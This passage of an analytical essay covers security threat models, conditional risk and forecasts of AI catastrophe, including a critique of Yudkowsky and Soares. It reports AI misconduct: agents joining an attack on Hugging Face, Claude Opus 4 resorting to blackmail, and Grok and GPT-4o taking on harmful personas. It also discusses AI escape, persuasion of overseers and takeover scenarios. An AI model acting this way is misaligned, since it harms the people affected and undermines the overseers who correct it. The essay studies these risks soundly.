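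Critics complained that the NRC was limiting the assumed attacker to save operators money, though the law does not let the NRC consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. The NRC denied this and cited the legal limits on what guards may carry. On either account, the assumption partly reflects the defenders' limits. A site that can defeat the specified attacker may still be unable to stop a stronger one, and the NRC did not claim that a stronger one is unlikely.

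The NRC describes dealing with threats beyond the design basis as a responsibility it shares with the military, the Department of Homeland Security, the police and other agencies. A 1967 rule, written when officials worried that Cuba might attack plants in Florida, had already excused operators from defending against enemies of the state. Some people wanted an exact boundary between the operator's duties and the government's, but the NRC thought that was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to keep fighting a force too strong for them, with decreasing effect, while others came to help.

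The assumed threat also changes over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* dates it to 1979 and describes regular reviews. In April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the agency ordered operators to prepare for a stronger attacker, and in 2007 it put similar requirements into the general rule. It added boat bombs and cyber attacks, and removed a phrase that had limited attackers to four-wheel-drive vehicles. The agency can change the restricted details of the threat without rewriting the regulation, as long as they stay within its wording.

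### A scale of attackers for AI companies

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed something similar for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The report sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each:

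- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND also described each class in terms of people, time and money. The fourth was roughly a hundred skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the fifth a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. A company that can't yet stop the strongest attackers can therefore still tell whether a new precaution takes it from level 2 to level 3. It couldn't measure any progress if the only level were for attackers who can do anything.

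The scale describes people who want to steal a model, so it does not establish what level of ability to assume in the model itself. Headcount may also become a poor measure of attackers' strength once they can use AI. About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having to recruit them.

### Why assumed attackers tend to grow

Every change the NRC described in 2007 kept or enlarged the assumed attacker's powers. The world had become more dangerous, or at least people thought so, but threat models can also be expected to grow for a more general reason. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that security experts can discover that they assumed too little but not that they assumed too much.

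Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that people can observe a break-in but can't observe security. A system that nobody has broken into may be secure, or its attackers may not have found the flaw yet. This makes it impossible to refute a claim such as "a password must have more than six characters to be secure." Refuting it would take a shorter password that is known to be secure, and no amount of trouble-free use can show that. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but a defender of the rule can reply that someone may break into his account tomorrow.

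One successful attack refutes the claim that a precaution is sufficient, but no observation shows that a precaution is unnecessary. Experts therefore correct their mistakes in only one direction, by adding precautions when new attacks appear.

Herley finds the same asymmetry in the assumptions behind mathematical proofs of security, where only assumptions about what attackers can't do can be proved wrong. If a cryptographer assumes that no attacker can solve a certain problem, an attacker who solves it will reveal the mistake. But if she assumes that attackers can read the file of stored passwords, nothing can show that she was wrong, even if none ever reads it.

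A single incident could refute the claim that no AI will talk a trained engineer into disabling a safeguard. But no failed attempt could refute the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk anyone into anything, because its defenders can say that the AI in question wasn't intelligent enough. Herley makes the same criticism of claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

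Testing whether a precaution improves security is hard, just as testing whether it is necessary is. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to watch millions of people for several years to detect any benefit from a precaution against it.

Worst-case assumptions can lead to requirements that nobody can meet. For example, experts tell people to use a different random password for every account. For 100 accounts with passwords of 40 random bits each, that means memorising 4,000 bits, plus another 525 to remember which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to learning the first 1,362 places of pi. Using a different password everywhere is enough to stop a theft at one shop from affecting an account at another, but people came to treat it as necessary. Steinhardt had a similar worry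 that worst-case assumptions lead to research problems that nobody can solve.

Herley's remedy for untestable warnings is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, evidence can count against the claim that "users who do this will lose fewer accounts over the next year." A warning about AI becomes a testable forecast in the same way if it describes the attacker and sets a deadline, such as a claim that an AI with certain stated abilities will get past a certain safeguard within a week.

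A later paper, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy and mathematical theorems do in Imre Lakatos's. This approach suits claims that a system is safe, because each successful attack is a counterexample. It helps less with Herley's problem, because nobody can produce a counterexample to the claim that an unprotected system is unsafe.

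Designers can still drop precautions by reasoning about what attackers would gain. In 2005 the NRC approved exemptions from several anti-theft rules for a power station that was testing four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and a thief would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. The NRC judged that the fuel would not attract thieves, although no observation had shown the precautions to be useless. That judgement depended on thieves having limited strength, time and skill. If thieves could have carried off anything and extracted plutonium at will, the NRC would have had no reason to relax the rules.

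### Treating a model as dangerous before finding that it is

AI companies have to choose safeguards before they can be certain what a model is able to do. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity.

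Later that year OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, before the model's release, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1 it named Astra as its first model at that level.

These announcements made different claims. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it chose safeguards that would be adequate if the model had dangerous abilities, but it did not claim that the model had them. In August it reported that its evidence about Astra was inconclusive. In September it made a claim about what Astra could do, which outside tests could in principle contradict. A count of the models OpenAI treated as High would not reliably measure how fast dangerous abilities were spreading, because it would include models treated that way only as a precaution.

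Herley's argument is a reason to ask for more detail when a company says it can't rule out that a model has some ability. No set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, since somebody may later find a better way to bring it out. The statement is informative only if the company also says which test result would have led it to rule the ability out. Otherwise it could say the same of every model it releases, and nobody could tell from the precaution which models were more dangerous.

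### Checking one power: persuasion

Persuasion matters particularly among the powers people attribute to a superintelligence because it could defeat safeguards that depend on human judgement. It is also one of the few such powers researchers can measure in present systems. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and they base their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests on that claim.

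Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and people persuade in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

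The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something non-political did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

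In the last experiment, professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much.

A critic's essay, *ai is not normal technology*, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. That judgment is premature for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no personal sacrifice. They had already objected to donation tests when discussing an earlier study in which people could give away a £20 bonus. People often donate to charity voluntarily, they pointed out, so such a test doesn't show whether an AI could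 talk someone into doing something dangerous. A test with £1 at stake is even weaker evidence. They also allowed the people in their comparison to work in teams and use simple automated tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text.

The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI moved participants' opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did, which should not have happened if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion. Human slowness also seems to have mattered a great deal in these conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it doesn't matter in most areas. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters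 disappeared. With those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims seemed to work about equally well.

A direct test of the prediction would have to ask people to do something that would seriously harm them, which an ethics committee would probably forbid. So the prediction may be hard to refute by experiment, though a real case of an AI talking someone into serious harm would be relevant evidence.

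The study supports assuming in a threat model that an AI can be more persuasive in text than a human expert, but not that it can persuade anyone of anything. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and had agreed to take part, and an engineer who has been warned that an AI may try to manipulate her could respond quite differently. On the other hand, the study used models from 2025 and early 2026, and a single decision to disable a safeguard could do damage long before the engineer changed her mind.

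The results with the slowed-down AI also suggest a precaution developers could take, which is to limit how much an AI writes to the people who check its work, and how quickly. In these experiments, similar limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached debater. They might not be enough for a more capable model, but a designer can test that. A designer who assumed the AI had unlimited powers of persuasion would have no reason to try.

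## What a design assumption says about probability

Once designers have decided how strong an attacker to plan for, they can estimate how likely that attacker is to get through. This estimate is a conditional risk, like a one-in-twenty chance that a skilled crew would get into a bank's vault if they tried. The overall chance of disaster may be far smaller, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Setting the probability of attack to 1

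Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security systems for the US Department of Energy, use a short formula for the risk to a guarded site. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, give it in this form:

risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(defence works)) × consequence

The middle term is the chance that an attack succeeds. The consequence can be measured in dollars or lives, and the risk has the same units. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the assumed attackers target a waterworks, that its defences stop them 80% of the time, and that a successful attack would cost $50 million. The risk is 0.001 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $10,000 a year.

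Designers often set the first term to 1, which amounts to leaving it out. DePoy, Phelan and colleagues (2006) did this in *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology*, their method for assessing combined physical and computer attacks. They call the result conditional risk because it assumes an attack, and they note that the overall risk also depends on how likely an attack is. The conditional risk for the waterworks is $10 million, a thousand times the loss its owner should expect in a year.

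The designers have a practical reason for leaving out the probability of an attack. Attacks on many high-consequence sites are so rare that estimates of their probability can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude (Durán, Wyss and colleagues, 2013, *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*). Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, lists what such an estimate has to cover. Some group, perhaps one nobody has heard of, must exist during the period in question. It must want what the attack would achieve, find a weakness, get the tools and skills, accept the costs and the chance of failure, and prefer this target to every other target it knows about. Any of these can change overnight. Norm Rasmussen, who led a pioneering study of reactor accidents in the 1970s, said in 1976 that he didn't believe the methods used for accidents could quantify security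 risks.

So these analysts leave out P(attack) because they can't estimate it well. They are not claiming that it is close to 1.

The number they are left with also depends heavily on the attacker they chose. Durán and colleagues warn that when a defence is near its breaking point, a small change in the assumed attacker can greatly change the chance that the defence works. The middle of the bank's three doors, for example, stops attackers up to strength 6. Raising the assumed strength from 6 to 7 changes the calculated chance of a break-in from 0% to 100%, even though the designer has learned nothing new about the local thieves.

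Designers also can't simply add up the conditional risks of different attacks. Suppose an attacker would succeed 30% of the time through the gate, 20% over the roof and 10% through the sewer. DePoy and colleagues would take the highest figure, 30%, because an attacker can choose the best path. A total of 60% would count one attacker three times. Similarly, ten escape plans that would each work 10% of the time don't make an AI's escape certain. Its chance of escaping would be 10% if it could try only one plan, and about 65% if it could try all ten and their chances were independent.

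### A worked AI example

The same formula applies to AI, although "attack" has to be split into the premises behind it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next 30 years there is a 0.5 chance that the most capable AI system has hostile aims, meaning that it would take control from people if it could. If it has such aims, there is a 0.2 chance that it also has the powers listed in some threat model. If it has both, there is a 0.9 chance that the defences fail. The probability of catastrophe by this route is

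0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09

or 9%. The designers of the defences will be most interested in the 0.9, since it means that their work would probably fail against the attacker they assumed. But anyone who quotes 90% as the chance of catastrophe has treated the hostile aims and the powers as certain.

The total risk may be higher than 9%, because catastrophe could come about in other ways. A hostile AI with fewer powers might still succeed, or people might do terrible harm with an AI that has no hostile aims of its own. With some more invented numbers, the whole estimate might look like this:

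| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aims and the assumed powers | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Hostile aims but fewer powers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No hostile aims | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.12 |

It is legitimate to add the last column because the cases can't overlap and each contribution already includes the chance of its case.

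The 0.2 is the chance that an AI with hostile aims has the assumed powers, which may differ from the chance for AI systems in general. It would be lower if developers tended to notice hostile aims while their systems were still weak, and higher if the training that made a system powerful also tended to make it hostile.

The terms can also affect one another. Wyss cites Anthony Cox, a former editor of the journal *Risk Analysis*, who thought analysts should finish with an estimate of how likely an attack is instead of starting with one. Attackers look at the defences before they decide whether to attack, so a better fence may reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. A hostile AI might likewise wait until it expected to win. In that case, better defences would reduce the risk by more than the formula implies, but defences would also fail more often in real attacks than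 in tests timed by the developers.

None of this makes the 9% reliable. Wyss grants that an analyst can always express her belief as a number, but he warns that the uncertainty is very large for rare events that depend on somebody's choices. A forecaster who recognised this might give a range for each term instead of a single value, and then be tempted to use the top of every range to be safe.

### How caution compounds

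The forecaster could defend raising the 0.5 to 0.8, the 0.2 to 0.5 and the 0.9 to 0.99 if each change were considered on its own. Together, the changes would raise her estimate to about 0.40, more than four times the original.

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), found the same thing in American agencies' estimates of cancer risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought a "plausible upper bound" on each risk, and its staff made cautious choices at every stage. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, they assumed that someone spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. When they extrapolated from mice to people, they compared doses by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimate about thirteenfold.

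If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst doubles each of them to be careful, her answer will be 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered two possible values for each of three factors. Their highest estimate of the risk was 35,000 times their lowest.

Percentiles show how far a cautious estimate can be from what the analyst intended. The 95th percentile of an uncertain quantity is the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities, each with a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of each quantity then follows a bell curve, and suppose all three curves have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645σ above its median.

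Multiplying the quantities means adding their logarithms. If the analyst sets all three at their 95th percentiles, the logarithm of her answer is 3 × 1.645σ above the middle. But independent uncertainties partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ. Measured in standard deviations, her answer is therefore

(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) = 1.645 × √3 ≈ 2.85

above the middle, which is close to the 99.8th percentile. She meant to leave a one-in-20 chance that the true risk was higher than her estimate, and she has left a chance of about one in 460. If the 95th percentile of each quantity is five times its median, her estimate is 125 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only about 16 times the median.

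*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) describes a method that researchers were increasingly using instead of building a 95th-percentile estimate from cautious inputs. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The analyst then reads the 95th percentile from the results.

The calculation doesn't apply exactly to the AI example, because lognormal quantities can exceed 1 and probabilities can't. It also assumes that the three quantities are independent. If they always rose and fell together, setting each at its 95th percentile would put the product at its own 95th percentile rather than a higher one. Estimates about AI probably fall between independence and this extreme. Faster progress than expected may give AI systems more power and their developers less time to prepare,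 so high values of two terms would tend to occur together.

Threat models compound cautious assumptions in the same way. An attacker who knows the design, has an accomplice inside and chooses the best moment is less likely than an attacker with any one of those advantages. Assuming all three makes the defence more expensive, but it needn't mislead anybody, because the designer, unlike the EPA's analysts, hasn't stated a probability.

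Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the expected value of a risk, the average of the possible values weighted by likelihood, and to leave caution to the officials who decide what to do. Some members of a National Academies committee disagreed. They thought the EPA should judge its standard assumptions partly by whether they tended to protect public health when the science was uncertain, as long as they were scientifically plausible. This approach may be good policy, but it produces risk estimates that are more likely to be too high than too low, which will mislead readers who take them for forecasts.

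### What hiring a guard reveals

People might also try to work out what somebody believes from the precautions she takes. Suppose a factory owner can hire a guard who would stop any attacker. The costs, in units of $100,000, are:

| | No attacker comes | An attacker comes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 1 | 1 |
| No guard | 0 | 10 |

If the owner uses minimax, she compares the worst result of each choice, a loss of 1 with the guard and 10 without, and hires the guard. She doesn't need a probability. If she wants to minimise her expected loss instead, she compares 1 with 10p, where p is the probability of an attack, and hires the guard if p is above 0.1. A passer-by who sees the guard can't tell whether she thinks an attack is certain, gives it a 15% chance or has no opinion.

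The more she could lose in an attack, the less her choice shows about how likely she thinks one is. If an attack would cost her 1,000 instead of 10, the guard would be worth hiring at any probability above 0.001. People who want expensive precautions against human extinction may therefore think extinction is quite unlikely.

In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a one-in-1,000 risk of fire, although their expected loss is $100. They pay the extra because they dislike the gamble. A passer-by who assumed that the premium equalled their expected loss would conclude that they put the risk at one in 500, twice what they believe.

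Minimax can even lead someone to choose the option with the higher expected harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a choice between two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a one-in-10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is one in 1,000. Someone using minimax would pick A, because B's worst-case risk is ten times higher. But B's overall risk is 5% of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000, which is half of A's. Nichols and Zeckhauser think that picking A would be a mistake. Someone who picks A by minimax may still know that B is probably safer.

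In many problems, the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who minimises expected loss under one particular prior (the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence). Statisticians call this prior the least favourable, because it makes the expected loss of even the best choice as high as possible. This result might seem to imply that making the minimax choice means holding a belief about probability after all.

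For the factory, the expected cost of the best choice is whichever is smaller, 1 or 10p. It is 0 when p is 0, rises to 0.5 when p is 0.05, reaches 1 when p is 0.1 and stays there. Every value of p from 0.1 to 1 is therefore least favourable. Treating the attack as certain is one way to justify the guard, but the owner would do equally well to hire him at a probability of 0.2. (At exactly 0.1 the two choices have the same expected cost.)

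The least favourable prior also depends only on the costs. If guards' wages rose so that hiring one cost 5, the range would shrink to between 0.5 and 1, even though the attackers had not changed.

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, works through a subtler case, which is how to estimate a proportion from a sample. Suppose a pollster asks n voters a question, X of them say yes, and she measures her error by its square. Her minimax estimate is

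(X + √n/2) / (n + √n)

If 20 out of 100 voters say yes, she should estimate 25/110, or about 23%. The formula pulls the answer towards a half because the ordinary estimate tends to have its largest errors there. She would get the same answer if she had started out believing the proportion was around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If she polled 10,000 voters, the matching prior would have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. But her opinion of the voters shouldn't depend on how many she is about to ask, so the prior is a feature of the method and she doesn't have to believe it.

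*Least-favourable distribution*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, similarly states that in practice people usually try to protect themselves against the greatest loss and are not guided by the least favourable distribution itself.

### When the inference is sound

A design assumption can still be evidence about probability if designers are more likely to adopt it when the threat is real. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

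new odds = old odds × (chance of adopting the assumption if the threat is real / chance of adopting it if it isn't)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that some threat is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that regulators have told sites to prepare for it, which she thinks they would do for 90% of real threats and 60% of unreal ones. Regulators are therefore 1.5 times as likely to give this instruction if the threat is real, so her estimate should rise only a little, to odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%.

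The Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied hundreds of real attacks before it chose its design basis threat, so its choice probably carries some information about attackers. In his omnipotence test, by contrast, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine an AI with unlimited power, whether or not any AI is likely to get it. Designers are therefore equally likely to apply the test if an AI will gain such power as if none will (a likelihood ratio of 1), so learning that somebody has applied it should not change the odds.

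Much better evidence comes from studying the threat itself. Biringer and Danneels rate the likelihood of an attack by asking whether a hostile group exists and could get access to the site, has the resources to do the damage, has shown an intention to attack or a history of attacking, and is preparing to attack this particular site. A group that isn't present gets the lowest rating, and the rating rises with each further condition the group meets. Even so, they treat the ratings as relative and use them mainly to rank threats. Biringer labels the threat rating a "relative score – not a probability" in *Security Risk Assessment* (2007), a set of slides on the same approach.

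For AI, the question of existence is whether some system is really searching for a way past its safeguards. If one is, it may be reasonable to go from "there is a flaw" to "the system will probably exploit it", since a search can find a disastrous action that random choice would almost always miss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an enclosure has a usable flaw, and a capable searcher would find it 95% of the time. The chance of an escape is about 29% if such a searcher is certainly present, but about 0.3% if there is only a 1% chance that one is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are good evidence that such searchers exist among systems trained and tested as they were, but much weaker evidence about systems with other training and other tasks.

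A record of attackers reaching the assumed power would also support the inference. Bleichenbacher's attack and the SHA-1 collision show that this sometimes happens, but two memorable successes aren't enough to estimate how often. A researcher could estimate the rate by listing the powers assumed in, say, 20-year-old threat models and checking how many of them real attackers have gained since. If attackers had gained 8 out of 20, 40% would be a reasonable starting estimate for a similar power over a similar period. The researcher would have to make the list before looking at the outcomes, or famous cases would dominate it. This estimate would be of little use for an AI that can out-plan all of humanity, because no earlier attacker has had a power much like that.

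Researchers can also test a premise directly. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues raise the probability that an AI can out-argue an expert in a text conversation, regardless of what a designer assumes. But evidence for one premise changes only the probability of that premise and of whatever depends on it. If new tests raised the chance of the assumed powers from 0.2 to 0.4 in the worked example, but gave no evidence about hostile aims or defences, the probability of that route would double from 0.09 to 0.18, still far below the conditional probability of 0.9.

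### Inferring that a worst case is unlikely

Calling superintelligence "only a worst-case assumption" does not imply that it is improbable. By Bayes' rule, making such an assumption would be evidence against a threat only if designers did so more often for unreal threats than for real ones, and there is no general reason to expect that.

Some worst-case assumptions are certainly true. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the system, and anyone can read a system that is a published standard. Other assumptions are uncertain but plausible. Designers of post-quantum encryption assume a quantum computer that can break current public-key encryption, which experts surveyed in 2024 thought unlikely within ten years but far from impossible.

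"Worst" describes how much harm a case would do, and its likelihood has to be determined separately. People may assume a worst case is unlikely because extreme values in statistics are improbable by definition. For example, a risk at or above the 99.8th percentile has only a 0.2% chance of being the true one. But a threat model doesn't correspond to any percentile unless somebody has worked out a distribution and chosen the attacker from it.

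An unlikely worst case can still account for most of the risk. In the table of AI cases, the combination of hostile aims and the assumed powers has only a 10% chance, but it contributes 0.09 of the total risk of 0.12. A critic who left it out because it probably won't happen would count only 0.03, a quarter of the total.

Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly warn against correcting the EPA's upper bounds by switching to the most likely estimate. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. The upper bound overstates this expected risk about fivefold, but the most likely estimate understates it by about half.

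## Whether published forecasts of catastrophe make that inference

A forecaster makes the faulty inference if she calls catastrophe likely because a defence would fail against an assumed attacker, without separate evidence that such an attacker will exist. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the obvious forecast to check first, because Yudkowsky also wrote the omnipotence test and could easily have treated a design assumption as a prediction.

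### What the book claims

The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods and current understanding, every person on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the argument with many quotations. The argument depends on three premises, about the AI's aims, its power and how many chances people will get.

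Nobody can predict how a trained language model will behave in new situations by inspecting its billions of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained to succeed will come to want things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win, but that it may not want what its developers rewarded. Evolution similarly favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a factual claim about training, whereas an engineer who assumed misalignment as a precaution would say only that the AI might have bad aims and that the design should allow for it.

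On power, the book compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human can anticipate. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible scenario. But they treat humanity's defeat as more than a possibility. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to a chapter called "We'd Lose", discusses technologies that an advanced AI "might realistically develop". It adds that the book itself answers the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Someone only applying the omnipotence test wouldn't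 need to answer that objection.

Yudkowsky's older essay *AGI Ruin* shows how a forecaster's assumption about power differs from a designer's. It describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory that can build better ones. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this much. A cryptographer wants an upper bound on the attacker's power. Her cipher still works if the real attacker is weaker than that, whereas Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would win is wrong if a real AI is weaker than his lower bound.

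Evidence can therefore count for or against the lower bound. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 weakens that objection but doesn't show that the beaker plan would work.

The last premise is that people will get only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas and survive mistakes, and a time after, when the ideas must already work. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers on Earth can only approximate Martian conditions, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. This premise is also a factual claim, that conditions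 after the change will differ enough to make methods that worked before it fail.

### Whether the design reply is open to its authors

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast, so it looks a little like a threat model, which also starts by supposing that a dangerous machine exists. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore fairly reply to a critic who expects no superintelligence for a century that a long timeline doesn't refute their claim about what would happen if somebody built one.

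But in a threat model, the designer assumes the attacker's aims and powers. Yudkowsky and Soares assume only that somebody builds the machine, then try to prove that it would have hostile aims and that people would lose. In the worked example from the previous section, a designer would assume the hostile aims and the powers and calculate the 0.9 chance that the defences fail. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that all three probabilities are close to 1 once the machine exists. They can't defend that claim by saying that designers may assume the worst.

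They also make predictions that aren't conditional. Kraus quotes the book as saying that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and reports that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Suppose that only a superintelligence could kill Roose in this way. Then

P(AI kills Roose) = P(someone builds it in his lifetime) × P(it kills him if they do)

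and the product can't be 99.5% unless each factor is at least 99.5%. Yudkowsky would have to be nearly certain that somebody will build a superintelligence within a few decades, although the book says little about when. He would also have to be nearly certain that governments won't adopt the treaty that he and Soares propose. The remark may have been casual, but as it stands it is a forecast of the most ordinary kind.

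The wider the gap in ability a forecaster assumes between AI and people, the easier it is to believe that people would lose, but the more evidence the forecaster needs that anybody will build such an AI. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "an Einstein at everything" understates what he means by superintelligence, and that he thinks more of the gap between a person and a mouse or an ant. People would surely lose to a hostile AI that far ahead of them. But the host asked why a company would build one when it could make a trillion dollars with something much less intelligent.

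### Where the book comes close to the inference

Yudkowsky and Soares give arguments, good or bad, for each premise, rather than simply assuming a terrible AI and then reporting it as likely. Still, two of their steps resemble the faulty inference.

Some forecasters of catastrophe go from counting possibilities to estimating a probability. They say that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of these goals would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Suppose 1,000 possible sets of goals would produce a friendly chatbot, and only ten of them would be good for people. If training chose one at random, there would be a 99% chance of a bad result. But if training were 100 times as likely to produce any given good set as any given bad one, the good sets would have a total weight of 1,000 against 990 for the bad ones, and the chances would be about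 even. A list of bad possibilities is enough for a designer who wants to know what could go wrong, but a forecaster also has to show how training selects from the list.

Barnett and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or trying to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the goals that could lead someone to share cookies are not generous. People eat the cookies anyway because they know something about why coworkers bake. The disagreement about AI is over whether anyone understands training well enough to trust an AI in the same way.

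The other step concerns what engineers can guarantee. The book compares aligning a superintelligence to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, and concludes that people can't align one with anything like their current knowledge. Its supplement adds that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

Suppose this is true, and a company has to choose blindly among 30 proposals, of which ten would work. No responsible engineer would go ahead, but the chance of failure would be two in three, far below 99.5%. Being unable to verify a design is a reason to reject it, but isn't by itself evidence that the design would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that hardly any of the proposals would work. That answer relies on their claim about aims, so their argument depends mostly on that claim.

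### Whether current systems count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter on aims contains effectively no empirical research. It relies on a conversation between two aliens and some stories about an imaginary chatbot called Mink. The nearest thing to evidence they found was in the online supplement, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives.

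Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are human, since Hitler was a real person, and that they are rare. In response to their essay, a commenter called S.K. described a stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and asked users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also argued that Grok's behaviour came from an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which hardly any person would have taken as a reason to play Hitler. S.K. added that even if AIs had human drives, that would be little comfort, given what Germans did under the Nazis.

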